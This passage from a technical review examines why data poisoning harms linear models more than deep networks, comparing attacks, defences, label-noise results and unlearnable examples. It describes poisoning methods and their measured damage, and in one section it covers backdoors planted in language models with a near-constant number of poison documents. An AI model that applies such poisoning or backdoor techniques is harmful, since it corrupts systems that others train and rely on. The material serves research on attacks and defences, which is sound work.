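The drops in the table need qualification because the MNIST poison could include pixel values outside the valid range. Lu and colleagues also measured the damage after clipping the poison to the range of the clean training images.

| Model | ε = 3% | 3%, clipped | ε = 10% | 10%, clipped | ε = 100% | 100%, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 22.97 | 11.28 | 63.83 | 26.77 | 67.01 | 28.99 |
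| Three-layer network | 6.10 | 3.25 | 9.77 | 5.10 | 12.05 | 6.53 |
| Convolutional network | 9.55 | 5.87 | 20.10 | 12.50 | 23.80 | 13.32 |

Clipping reduced the accuracy drops by 39% to 51% at ε = 3%. The remaining drops were two to five times as large as TGDA's, so valid images can do much more harm than TGDA's attack did. All three clipped attacks lowered accuracy by more than 3 points, which exceeds the share of poison, though only barely for the three-layer network.

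Adding more poison did not make up for the clipping. For all three models, clipped poison at ε = 100% did less damage than unclipped poison at ε = 10%. Raising the clipped budget from 10% to 100% lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.82 points. If a shortage of poison were the only obstacle, ten times as much should have lowered accuracy more. A better search within the valid range might still find poison that does more damage, particularly if Lu and colleagues clipped the images only after finishing the optimisation.

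Lu and colleagues list clipped results, in which pixel values stay valid, only for MNIST. On CIFAR-10, they report that Gradient Canceling lowers ResNet-18's accuracy by 13.73 points, while Engstrom and colleagues report a drop of less than one point when pixel values must be valid. The two teams' set-ups may differ in other ways, but the larger drop should not be treated as the effect of poisoning with 3% valid images.

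How freely the attacker can change the input also matters when the victim trains only a linear layer. *Trustworthy Machine Learning with Data in the Wild* (Lu, 2025) describes attacks on a classifier whose earlier layers stay frozen after pre-training on unlabelled images. With 3% poison and no constraint, Gradient Canceling lowered accuracy by 29.54 points when the last layer was trained on the same dataset as the frozen layers, and by 39.35 points when it was trained on a different one. When the same amount of poison had to look like ordinary images, accuracy fell by only 2.50 and 4.40 points. This constraint is stricter than requiring valid pixel values, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of clipping.

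Attacks that alter existing images face a similar trade-off. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) tests an attack that alters part of a training set, changing each pixel by at most 8 to 25 of 255 brightness steps. The attack worked well at the largest limit, but it had to alter at least 40% of the images because 20% was not enough. An attacker who can change each image only slightly seems to need to alter many more images.

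Extreme poison is also easier to filter out. A defence called Sever removes as many training examples as the attacker added, choosing those whose gradients stand out most from the rest. At ε = 3%, it reduced the convolutional network's loss of accuracy from 9.55 to 5.55 points with unclipped poison, and from 5.87 to 4.36 with clipped poison. For the three-layer network with clipped poison, it reduced the loss from 3.25 to 2.26 points, below the share of poison. Sever helped less when there was more poison. With clipped poison at ε = 100%, it restored only 0.81 points of the convolutional network's accuracy.

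Another defence trains many models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote. Against 0.8% poison, it reduced the convolutional network's accuracy loss from 2.77 to 1.66 points. But splitting the data into 1,200 parts had already lowered clean accuracy from 99.13% to 95.53%, a larger drop than the attack caused without the defence.

### The gap under a stronger attack

Gradient Canceling did far more damage than TGDA to both logistic regression and the convolutional network, so the ratio between their accuracy losses hardly changed. Under TGDA, logistic regression lost 2.5 times as many points of accuracy as the network. Under Gradient Canceling, it lost 2.4 times as many with unclipped poison and 1.9 times as many with clipped poison. With halved target weights, the ratio was 3.7. As with TGDA, relative error increased more for the network. Unclipped poison multiplied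 the network's error by twelve and logistic regression's by four.

These ratios are hard to interpret because the attacks' target weights were not equally harmful. The target for logistic regression would lower its accuracy by 70.87 points, and the target for the convolutional network would lower its accuracy by only 24.78, with roughly the same τ for both. Harmful weights might be harder to reach in a network, but the difference might equally reflect the tighter limit on overwriting the network's weights, which ruled out the target that would have lowered its accuracy by 86.15 points. A fair comparison would search for the most harmful target that poisoning can reach in each model with the same budget and feature bound.

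An attack can also fail to reach its target when the budget is large enough. Lu and colleagues aimed Gradient Canceling at the logistic regression weights that TGDA had produced with ε = 1. With the same budget, Gradient Canceling lowered accuracy by only 5.53 points, compared with TGDA's 8.97. The newer attack therefore did less damage than the budget allowed, even though the model was convex.

The network results also depend on how the victim trains. Lu and colleagues retrained every model from scratch with the same random seed, the number that determines the starting weights. If the clean network used to make the target also began from that seed, the retrained network started from weights that already led to a point near the target. A victim using a different seed might end up far from the target, where the poison no longer cancels the clean gradient. For a convex model with a single minimum,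 the seed makes no difference once training has converged. Any advantage from the shared seed would therefore have increased only the networks' accuracy losses, and the gap between convex models and networks would be wider for a victim using a different seed.

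## The case that networks absorb bad examples without changing elsewhere

A linear model has one flat boundary, so when training shifts it to fit a bad example, the scores of distant inputs change too. A large network may be able to bend its boundary around the bad example and leave the rest almost where it was. If so, poison would do little harm to average accuracy, however well the attacker searched for it. In 2018, Demontis and colleagues described this as a common belief.

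### One bad point under a stiff rule and a flexible one

In the earlier least-squares example, one poison point at $(10, -10)$ flattened the line $y = wx$ through a hundred clean points at $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. Now give the model a second feature $b(x)$, a bump that equals 1 when $x$ is within half a unit of 10 and 0 everywhere else:

$$y = wx + v\,b(x).$$

Training can fit all 101 points exactly with $w = 1$ and $v = -20$. The prediction at 10 is then −10, which matches the poisoned label. Outside the bump, every prediction is the same as before the attack, so only test inputs between 9.5 and 10.5, where there are no clean data, get a wrong answer.

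This version favors the flexible model, because its only bump sits exactly where the poison is. We don't know in advance which examples are bad, so a fairer version also has bumps around 1 and −1. The model can then fit the training data exactly with any slope $w$, because the bumps make up the difference. Gradient descent from zero reaches the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, which here has $w \approx -0.95$. This model fits every clean training point perfectly, but for a test input at 3 it predicts about −2.9 instead of 3.

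A model with enough capacity to fit a bad point without changing its predictions elsewhere may still not do so. Whether it does depends on which of the many perfect fits to the training data it reaches in training.

### Networks can memorise random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) measured how much a network can memorise. They replaced the labels of the CIFAR-10 training images with random ones and trained standard networks without adjusting any settings. A small version of Inception, a convolutional network with about 1.65 million weights, fitted every random label. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about the same as guessing, compared with 85.75% after training on the true labels. On ImageNet, a larger Inception fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes. Networks could also fit random labels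 when the images were pure noise.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can fit any labels for $n$ different inputs of $d$ numbers each. That is about 103,000 weights for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 numbers each. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats the random-label results as a puzzle, because models this flexible generalise well when the labels are true.

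Experiments in which only some of the labels are wrong are more relevant to poisoning. Zhang and colleagues gave each image a random label with probability $p$. The networks fitted the whole training set at every $p$, but their test error rose steadily, reaching 90% when all labels were random. The wrong labels therefore did harm even though the networks memorised them. But each wrong label also replaced a correct one, so part of the rise may come from having less clean data.

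### Wrong labels that cancel out

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem by keeping all the clean examples and adding randomly labelled ones, much as an attacker who can only add data would.

| Dataset | Random labels per clean label | Network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 4-layer convolutional network | 91% |
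| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 101-layer ResNet | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 18-layer ResNet | 70% |

The ImageNet figure counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the network's five best guesses. A hundred random labels per clean one is a poison fraction of 10,000%. With that much noise on MNIST, the accuracy of a perceptron, which is a linear model, fell to about 40%, and networks with more layers generally stayed more accurate. Of the random-label results, this comparison most directly supports the idea that networks tolerate bad examples better than linear models.

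However, the networks can't have achieved this by memorising. Most of the noisy examples were repeated copies of the clean images, so the same image could appear with all ten labels, and no network can fit them all. The correct label often wasn't even an image's most common one. With 100 random labels and one clean label, each wrong class gets about 10 labels and the correct class about 11, so chance can easily reverse the order. To find the correct label, the network has to combine evidence from many similar images rather than fit each one separately. In a smaller test, using new images for the noisy examples instead of repeated ones made essentially no difference.

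Rolnick and colleagues suggest that the gradients of random labels roughly cancel, while those of the correct labels add up. Their results fit this explanation. Networks tolerated more noise when each training step averaged over more examples. When they replaced the random labels with their average effect on the loss, which imitates an infinitely large batch, accuracy no longer fell as the noise increased. Networks also needed more clean labels when there was more noise. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 clean labels with 10 random labels for each, and about 10,000 with 50 for each.

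One of their experiments suggests that networks absorb some bad examples locally. They added randomly labelled images from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes, to CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell only about half as much as it did with mislabelled CIFAR-10 images. Images of pure noise did no appreciable harm in any amount. They look nothing like the test images, so a network can fit them without changing its predictions on the test set. In the least-squares example, by contrast, the poison did damage because it was far from the clean data.

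There is also a theoretical limit on how much random noise a learner can tolerate. Suppose that each of $K$ classes is equally likely to replace any other, and that a label is wrong with probability $p$. The correct label remains the most common as long as

$$1 - p > \frac{p}{K-1}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p < \frac{K-1}{K}.$$

*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as the training set grows, provided the share of randomly mislabeled examples stays below a limit. For ten classes, that limit is 90%.

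Linear models can survive random noise too. In the least-squares example without poison, flipping 20 of the 100 labels lowers the slope from 1 to 0.6, but the prediction still has the right sign for every clean input. Rolnick and colleagues stress that their noise is not adversarial, and the wrong labels in their experiments never depend on the particular image. An attacker crafting poison, by contrast, can choose images and labels so that their gradients reinforce each other.

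### Wrong labels in one place

Even without optimisation, wrong labels do much more harm when they are concentrated in groups of similar images than when they are spread at random. Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018), in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, changed 20% of the MNIST training labels in each of these ways. A convolutional network still reached almost 100% accuracy with the random errors, but only about 80% with the concentrated ones. To find the groups, they clustered the images of each class using features from a network trained on clean data. In each class, they then gave all the images in one cluster the same wrong label.

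Drory and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the network to a $k$-nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the most common label among the $k$ training examples most similar to it. The network's output probabilities roughly matched the mix of labels among similar training images.

With two classes and 20% of labels wrong at random, a vote among five neighbours is wrong 5.8% of the time, and a vote among 25 is wrong 0.04% of the time. If the wrong labels are concentrated, all the neighbours of some inputs are mislabelled, and a larger vote does not help.

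Drory and colleagues used a held-out set to decide when to stop training early, partly because memorising wrong labels could have made the network less resistant to them. Their results therefore support the idea that a network predicts correctly where correct labels outnumber wrong ones nearby, but don't show that it can memorise poisoned examples without harm.

Under a pure local vote, an attack also could not lower accuracy by much more than its poison fraction. In a region where the clean labels agree, the wrong label wins only if poison examples outnumber clean ones. An attacker with a poison fraction of 3% could therefore take over regions that contain about 3% of the clean data, and accuracy would fall by about three points.

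But on CIFAR-10, TGDA and Engstrom and colleagues' attack lowered networks' accuracy by well over the percentage of training data they poisoned, so local voting cannot be the whole explanation. Near the border between two classes, the clean labels are already mixed, so less poison is enough to change the majority label. Poison can also change the features the network learns, and therefore which images count as similar.

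### When overfitting does no harm

Memorising wrong labels can be almost harmless. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) gives precise conditions for when this is true of a linear model with more weights than training examples. Each label is a linear function of the input plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Many sets of weights fit the noisy labels exactly, and the model uses the one with the smallest sum of squares. Bartlett and colleagues ask how much worse its predictions are than those of the true linear function.

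The answer depends on how the inputs vary. Let $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$ be their variances along the principal directions, from the strongest to the weakest. For a cut-off $k$, define two measures of how many directions are left after the first $k$:

$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{i>k} s_i}{s_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{\left(\sum_{i>k} s_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i>k} s_i^2} .$$

If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both measures equal the number of those directions. Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k$ is at least a constant times the number of examples $n$. Up to constant factors, fitting the noise then adds a squared error of

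$$\sigma^2 \left( \frac{k^*}{n} + \frac{n}{R_{k^*}} \right).$$

The first term is the usual error from estimating a few important weights from noisy data. The second is the error from spreading the rest of the noise over the weak directions, and it is small if there are far more weak directions than examples.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 training examples, five directions with variance 1 and a million with variance 0.00001. Then $k^* = 5$ and $R_{k^*}$ is a million, so the bracket is $0.005 + 0.001 = 0.006$. Each weak direction absorbs a tiny part of the noise, much as the bump absorbed the poison, and has hardly any effect on predictions for new inputs. Learning the true function well also requires the total variance, divided by the largest single variance, to be small compared with $n$, and here that ratio is 15. If there were only 1,000 directions, all with equal variance, the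 noise could not be spread thinly enough, and the added error would be at least a constant multiple of $\sigma^2$.

Since this result is about a linear model, whether a model can absorb bad labels depends on having many spare directions that matter little for prediction, not simply on whether it is linear or deep. Having more weights than examples is not enough. Biggio and colleagues' linear SVM had 785 weights and only 100 training images, so it could have fitted any labels if no image was a weighted sum of the others. A single poison image could still raise its error sharply.

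The theorem does not cover poisoning. It assumes the noise averages to zero for every input and the training and test inputs come from the same distribution. An attacker breaks the first assumption by choosing the labels and the second by choosing the inputs. The least-squares model with three bumps also used the smallest weights that fit the data, yet one distant poison point reversed its slope.

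The theorem also does not apply directly to deep networks. Very wide networks can behave almost like linear functions of their weights, but Bartlett and colleagues point out that even these networks do not meet the theorem's assumption about independent components of the input. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that linear regression generally loses this protection when the true relationship isn't linear, even when the noise is random. According to *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025), benign overfitting is much less well understood outside linear regression, even for linear classifiers.

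### Does flexibility help the attacker?

Demontis and colleagues found that, among models trained with the same algorithm, poisoning reduced accuracy more in the more flexible ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if flexibility helped a model absorb poison. They compared weakly regularised (more flexible) and strongly regularised versions of linear SVMs, SVMs with an RBF kernel, logistic regression and ridge classifiers. They trained the models to tell 8s from 9s using 500 MNIST images, with poison making up as much as 20% of the training data. The weakly regularised version lost more accuracy for all four algorithms. On a face recognition task, the difference was statistically significant for three of the four.

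The linear results do not contradict local absorption. Weaker regularisation lets a linear model use larger weights, but its boundary stays flat, so it still can't fit a bad point without affecting distant inputs. The RBF results are harder to reconcile with it, because an RBF SVM can draw a boundary around a single point and was still more vulnerable with less regularisation.

Demontis and colleagues tested neural networks with poison made for other models, because they considered efficient poisoning attacks on networks an open problem. The networks were fairly robust to poison made for strongly regularised linear models. The researchers suggest that the networks had enough capacity to fit these unusual images without changing how they classified the others. This is a weak test, however, since the networks may have resisted the poison only because it was not designed for them. Demontis and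 colleagues also warn against comparing complexity across learning algorithms, so their results do not imply that a deep network is more vulnerable than a linear SVM.

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2020), in *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*, directly attacked a network with two hidden layers and 266,433 weights. It learned to tell dogs from fish using 2,048 precomputed features per image. With 512 training examples, it had far more weights than it needed to memorise the poison. When the penalty on large weights was very small, 85 poison points, or 16.6% of the size of the training set, raised the test error to 12%. A large penalty kept the error stable under attack but made the network less accurate when there was no attack.

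Carnerero-Cano and colleagues then let the victim choose the penalty for each layer using 171 trusted examples. The penalties increased as the attacker added poison, especially in the later layers. With these penalties, the network was more accurate without an attack than it was with either fixed penalty, and its error under attack rose moderately before levelling off at about 10% poison. Logistic regression followed a similar pattern on three datasets. Koh and colleagues, in contrast, found that a stronger penalty failed to protect the Enron SVM, but the two attacks made different assumptions about the victim.

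In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023), the same group extended the work to more datasets, including CIFAR-10. They argue that regularisation matters for deep networks because the capacity that helps the victim also gives the attacker more freedom to shape the boundary.

These results show that spare capacity alone does not protect a network, but the two-layer network may still have absorbed some of the poison locally, since even with the very small penalty its error rose by less than the share of poison. That network was also small and trained on precomputed features, so the result may not carry over to a deep network that learns its features from pixels. In larger networks, ordinary weight decay may make less difference. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, it raised Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 85.75%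 to 86.03%, and Inception could still memorise random labels with weight decay.

### Why a backdoor can still succeed

Local fitting protects average accuracy only because ordinary test inputs rarely fall in the regions that the poison changes. A backdoor attacker adds a trigger that moves an input into such a region. In the example with a single bump, the bump leaves the model right about ordinary inputs near 1 and −1, but it also lets anyone who can move an input to 10 make the model give the wrong answer.

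Backdoors also differ in how much poison they need. Near ordinary inputs, clean examples counteract the poison, so the poison's share of the data matters. Clean examples hardly ever contain the backdoor's trigger, so almost nothing counteracts the poison there. A fixed number of poison examples might therefore be enough to teach the model a backdoor, however much clean data the training set contains.

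Experiments on language models found roughly this pattern. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters while training them from scratch on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant across these sizes. As a fraction of the training data, that number is about 43 times smaller in the largest dataset than in the smallest, so measuring this attack by its poison fraction would be misleading. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

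Their result shows that resistance to indiscriminate poisoning is no evidence of resistance to backdoors. Extra clean data can outweigh bad examples near ordinary inputs, but it does little to correct a model's response to a trigger that never appears in that data. The result does not prove that networks fit poison locally, because the experiments used models trained to predict text, not to classify images, and larger models may also learn more from each document.

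## Experiments that separate the explanations

Most of the evidence so far fits more than one of the four explanations. Experiments that vary what the attacker can do are more informative because the explanations imply different results for them.

### A linear classifier on frozen features

People with few labelled images often start with a network already trained on a large unlabelled collection. They freeze this network and use it as a feature extractor, which turns each image into a list of numbers. They then train only a linear classifier, called the head, on those numbers. Because the features are fixed, training the head is a convex problem, as in logistic regression.

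If attacks on networks fail because attackers can't predict how training will respond, freezing the feature extractor should make the attacks much more damaging. The same should happen if networks absorb poison locally, because a head that sorts 512 features into ten classes has only 5,130 weights, far too few to fit 50,000 images one by one. A small poisoning budget should also do more damage, since the poison has to cancel only the head's gradient. If the data explain the gap, convexity should matter little, and the damage should depend on how well the features separate the classes and how far the attacker can move the poison's features.

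Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran this experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*. In the fine-tuning version, the extractor was a ResNet-18 pre-trained on the same images without their labels. In the transfer version, it was a larger ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet. The attacker knew the extractor's weights, the training data and the training procedure, and gave each poison image the label of the clean image it was made from.

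For one poison example with features $z$ and label $y$, the gradient for the head's class-$k$ weights is

$$\nabla_{w_k} \ell = (p_k - \mathbb 1[y = k])\, z,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the head gives to class $k$. The factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, so an example can pull hard on the head only if its features are large. Gradient Canceling needs poison whose pulls offset those of the clean data at a chosen set of bad weights.

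The attacker can look for such poison by changing an image's pixels and passing it through the frozen extractor (an input-space attack) or by setting $z$ directly (a feature-space attack). Few real attackers could set $z$, but the feature-space attack measures how fragile the head is on its own. The table gives accuracy drops in percentage points at ε = 3%. The "constrained" attacks kept pixel values within the range of the clean images and penalised changes to the starting image.

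| Attack | Fine-tuning | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| *Clean accuracy* | *89.71%* | *93.03%* |
| TGDA, unconstrained images | 4.28 | 5.19 |
| TGDA, constrained images | 2.19 | 3.32 |
| Gradient Canceling, unconstrained images | 29.54 | 39.35 |
| Gradient Canceling, constrained images | 2.50 | 4.40 |
| Gradient Canceling, features written directly | 36.61 | 43.02 |

Convex training alone did not make the classifier easy to poison. When the poisoned images were constrained, the head lost between 2 and 4.5 points of accuracy, about as much as whole networks had lost to TGDA. Even without constraints, TGDA lowered the fine-tuned head's accuracy by 4.28 points, less than the 5.54 points a ResNet-18 trained from scratch had lost to it in 2022.

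The head is nevertheless very fragile. An attacker who could set the features directly did almost all the damage that the target weights allowed, using features only slightly larger than ordinary ones. Doing similar damage by changing the images required pixel values about 100 times as large as normal in the fine-tuning version and 290 times in the transfer version, and the resulting images looked like noise.

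So the difficulty lies in finding an acceptable image that has the harmful features. Such images may not exist, or the search may miss them. To improve the search, Lu and colleagues split it into stages. They first calculated the harmful features $\zeta$, then picked the training image $x'$ whose features were nearest, and changed it into a poison image $\nu$ by minimising

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f(\nu) - \zeta \rVert^2 + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\lVert x' - \nu \rVert^2,$$

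where $f$ is the extractor and $\beta$ sets the penalty for changing the image. With $\beta = 0.25$, pixel values in the fine-tuning version stayed roughly within the normal range, and the accuracy drop grew from 2.50 to 6.30 points. Better optimisation therefore more than doubled the damage, though the head still lost far less than it did when the attacker wrote the features directly. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.05 raised the drop to 14.37 points, but pixel values then reached 5.5 times the normal range.

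In the transfer version, the same method with $\beta = 0.25$ seemed to lower accuracy by 21.53 points. But 181 of the 1,500 poison images had abnormally large pixel values, and deleting them reduced the drop by about two-thirds, to 7.21 points.

Weak optimisation may still explain why poisoning does little damage, but nonconvex training can't be what limits the attack here. The results fit better with a limit on the inputs an attacker can use, which also partly explains why the damage differs between datasets. They also count against local absorption as the main reason for robustness, because a classifier head with little capacity to memorise still lost only a few percentage points of accuracy when the poison images looked ordinary.

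Lu and colleagues also conclude that acceptable poison is harder to make for a frozen extractor than for a network trained end to end, but that comparison is weaker. Constraints reduced the fine-tuning drop by 27 points, compared with about 10 in their earlier end-to-end work. However, the earlier clipped results were for MNIST, and the attacker only had to keep pixel values valid, not keep the image close to its starting point.

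The transfer version was easier to poison under every attack. The researchers suggest that this is largely because the dataset changed, but they also changed the network, the number of features and the image size. The most vulnerable task was PatchCamelyon, in which the classifier looks for cancer in tissue scans. Constrained Gradient Canceling lowered its accuracy by 11.03 points with 150 poison images, compared with 4.40 on CIFAR-10. PatchCamelyon images look very different from ImageNet photographs, but the task also had only 5,000 training images, two classes and a clean accuracy of 79.12%. We would expect a large drop on such a task if the data explanation is right.

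Changing the type of extractor made less difference. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, had a clean accuracy of 98.90% on CIFAR-10 and lost 4.28 points to the constrained attack. An extractor trained on pairs of images and captions lost 4.39 points.

### New poison at every training step

In federated learning, attackers who submit changes to the weights can see the current model and adapt as it trains. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) gives a data poisoner the same advantages. The attacker sees the weights before each update and adds new images to the batch, the small group of examples used for that update. The attacker can't see the clean images in the batch, but estimates their gradient from similar data.

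With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), one update is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\left[(1-\lambda)\, g_{\text{clean}} + \lambda\, g_{\text{poison}}\right],$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and the two gradients are averages. The attacker only has to predict the next weights, so the response derivative, which is unreliable for deep networks, is no longer needed. If poor prediction has held attacks back, a small share of poison should now do much more harm.

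If networks resist poison by memorising it, new poison images should do more damage than fixed ones, because the network never sees the same poison image twice. If they resist it because there is too little of it, there is no reason to expect a big change, since the dataset and the share of poison in each batch (λ) stay the same. At λ = 1%, the poison gradient must still be more than 99 times as large as the clean one to reverse the update.

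The attack uses gradient inversion, a technique from privacy research that reconstructs training images from the gradients they produced. The attacker starts with a harmful gradient and adjusts an image until training on it would produce a similar gradient. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and the network under attack had 1.6 million weights, so most gradients don't correspond exactly to any image.

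Bouaziz and colleagues tried to imitate three harmful gradients. One reverses the direction of the update, and another turns it at a right angle so that training stalls. The third, called Little is Enough, is

$$g_{\text{poison}} = g_{\text{clean}} - z\,\sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ holds the standard deviation of each weight's gradient across examples and the attacker chooses the number $z$. A standard deviation is never negative, so this gradient adds an upward push to every weight at each update.

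For comparison, they also let the attacker submit these gradients directly. With plain averaging, all three reduced the network to about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, no better than random guessing, even when the attacker's share was only 1%. When the attacker had to use valid images, the result depended on how the victim trained the network.

| Network and training rule | Effect of poison made of valid images |
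|---|---|
| Convolutional network, SGD, plain averaging | With 1% poison, Little is Enough made three of four runs diverge |
| Convolutional network, SGD, MultiKrum | With 5% poison, Little is Enough greatly reduced accuracy |
| Convolutional network, Adam, plain averaging | Training slowed but did not collapse |
| Small vision transformer, Adam | The other two attacks caused a collapse, but only with much more poison |

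The MultiKrum defence discards the gradients furthest from the rest, here about a tenth of them. It kept 92% of the Little is Enough images at a 1% share and none of the images made to reverse the update. Adam, a common alternative to SGD, rescales each update so that a few huge gradients can't move the weights far. Under Adam, Little is Enough lowered the network's best validation accuracy from 67.1% to 66.3% at a 1% share and to 62.1% at 20%. At the 20% share, the network also took 22 passes through the data to reach its best accuracy, instead of four.

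The SGD result supports the optimisation explanation. Once the attacker no longer had to plan for the whole of training, valid images making up 1% of each batch were enough to ruin a convolutional network. Under Adam, however, direct gradients at the same 1% share lowered accuracy to 10%, while images hardly lowered it. The attacker had the same knowledge and timing with gradients as with images, so the difference comes from having to produce the gradient with an image. As with the frozen extractor, it is unclear whether suitable images don't exist or the search didn't find them.

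Little is Enough also did the most damage when pixel values were unrestricted, less when the poison had to be a valid image, and least when it had to stay very close to a real one. Keeping the weights from the best point in training reduced the damage. A victim whose training diverged would probably notice.

The 1% figure is not comparable with an ordinary poison fraction because the victim reuses the same clean images in each of 50 passes, while the attacker supplies new poison for every batch. Over a full run, a 1% share adds up to about half as many different poison images as there are clean ones. This attacker has more information and more poison than one who adds 1% to a dataset before training. Bouaziz and colleagues also did not run the attack on a linear model trained on the same images, so the result provides little evidence about whether such a model would have been easier to ruin.

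### Two hundred images made in advance

*Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, September 2026) also uses gradient inversion, but its attacker prepares the poison once, before training. The attack was tested on MNIST against a fully connected network that uses rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU passes on positive values and outputs zero for negative ones. If its input is negative for every training example, no gradient flows through it and it may never recover.

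The attacker first puts a private copy of the network into a bad state, either by picking 75 real training images whose order pushes down the weights of a chosen layer, or by rearranging the copy's weights so that many units are likely to output zero. The attacker then makes images whose gradients in that state point the same way as those of a chosen digit, and labels them as that digit.

Li and colleagues added 200 such images to the 60,000 clean ones (a 0.33% poison fraction). After five passes through the data, accuracy was about 86–88% in most runs, versus about 96% without poison. The attacker needs full knowledge of the model, loss function and training data, which the researchers compare to the access of an insider or a compromised training service. But the attacker doesn't see or change the victim's weights during training, and the victim starts from its own initial weights and shuffles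 the data. This is much less access than Bouaziz and colleagues assume, and about as much as Lu, Kamath and Yu gave their attackers in 2022.

If the result holds up, it would be strong evidence that earlier searches missed harmful poison. One of those searches, Gradient Canceling, lowered the accuracy of a three-layer MNIST network by 6.10 points, even with nine times as much poison and unrestricted pixel values. But each condition in the new study was a single run, and some networks recovered within the five passes. With the first method, poison labelled 9 had almost no effect. Under the second method, accuracy with poison labelled 6 stayed near 87% for four passes, then rose to about 94–95%.

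Poisoning all ten digits used ten times as many images, yet accuracy returned to nearly the clean level with both methods. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a shortage of poison limits the damage. The loss may also come from the network no longer recognising one digit, which would lower accuracy by about ten points because each digit makes up about a tenth of the test set. The study reports only overall accuracy, which can't show whether this happened or how many units died. It also doesn't compare the poison with 200 ordinary mislabelled images, so the contribution of gradient inversion is unknown.

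### Altering every image slightly

To make unlearnable examples, the attacker changes every training image by an amount too small for people to notice and leaves the labels alone. The poison fraction (poisoned images divided by clean images) is then infinite because no clean images remain.

If poisoning is weak because the usual budgets are too small, an attacker who can alter every training image should do enormous damage. If the main obstacle is weak optimisation, simple methods should still fail even with this much control. Local absorption would no longer protect the network, because no clean images would remain to hold its predictions in place. The prediction of the data explanation is less clear. Tight limits on the changes to each image should reduce the damage, but they may matter less when the attacker changes all the images in a coordinated way than when the attacker adds only a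 few.

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, used a very simple method. They trained a network on clean data, fixed its weights $w_{\text{clean}}$, and changed each training image $x_i$ by a small $\delta_i$ to maximise that network's loss:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \sum_i \ell(w_{\text{clean}};\, x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i), \qquad |\delta_i| \le \tfrac{8}{255} \text{ for every pixel value}.$$

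Adversarial examples, which attackers normally use to fool a trained model, can also be used to poison training data. This doesn't require predicting how the victim will train or using bilevel optimisation. A new ResNet-18 trained on the altered CIFAR-10 images reached a test accuracy of 6.25%, compared with 94.56% after clean training. Random noise of the same size lowered accuracy only to 90.52%. The poison also worked on four other kinds of network. On ImageNet, a version that moved every image of a class towards the same wrong class cut accuracy from 66.56% to 1.45%.

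The victim network fitted 99.99% of the altered training images but correctly classified only 6.16% of the original versions, which were nearly identical. Deep networks are therefore not generally robust to small changes in their training data, and ruining their accuracy doesn't always require careful bilevel optimisation.

### Why small changes can replace the real features

Yu and colleagues proposed in 2022 that these attacks work by creating shortcuts. If every altered dog contains one faint pattern and every altered cat another, the network can tell the classes apart without learning what dogs and cats look like. Clean test images don't contain the patterns, so the network can't classify them reliably.

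A rough calculation shows why a faint pattern can be easy to learn. Suppose an attacker raises or lowers each of an image's 3,072 values by 8/255, following a fixed pattern of signs. A linear filter that matches the pattern adds up these changes, so its output shifts by $3072 \times 8/255 \approx 96$. If the original values typically vary by about 0.25 around their average and the signs are random, that variation typically shifts the output by only about 14. The filter can therefore detect the pattern almost perfectly, even though each value has changed by only 3% of its full range.

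*A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Hapuarachchi and Xiong, 2026) reports Yu and colleagues' finding that linear models could sort the added changes by class with more than 90% accuracy for four attacks. Yu and colleagues also found that artificial patterns that a linear model can separate were effective poison, which suggests that a shortcut is enough for an attack to succeed.

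Hapuarachchi and Xiong then tested the altered images themselves, since someone who collects them won't have the originals to subtract. Logistic regression fitted the labels of 48.04% of the clean CIFAR-10 training images, 99.98% of those with error-minimising noise (the 2021 method that popularised the term "unlearnable examples"), and 76.12% of those altered with Fowl and colleagues' method.

Shortcuts can also be nonlinear. Autoregressive poisoning changes pixels according to a rule that links each value to its neighbours. Logistic regression fitted only 48.75% of the poisoned images, about the same share as for clean images, but the attack still sharply lowers the accuracy of networks trained from scratch.

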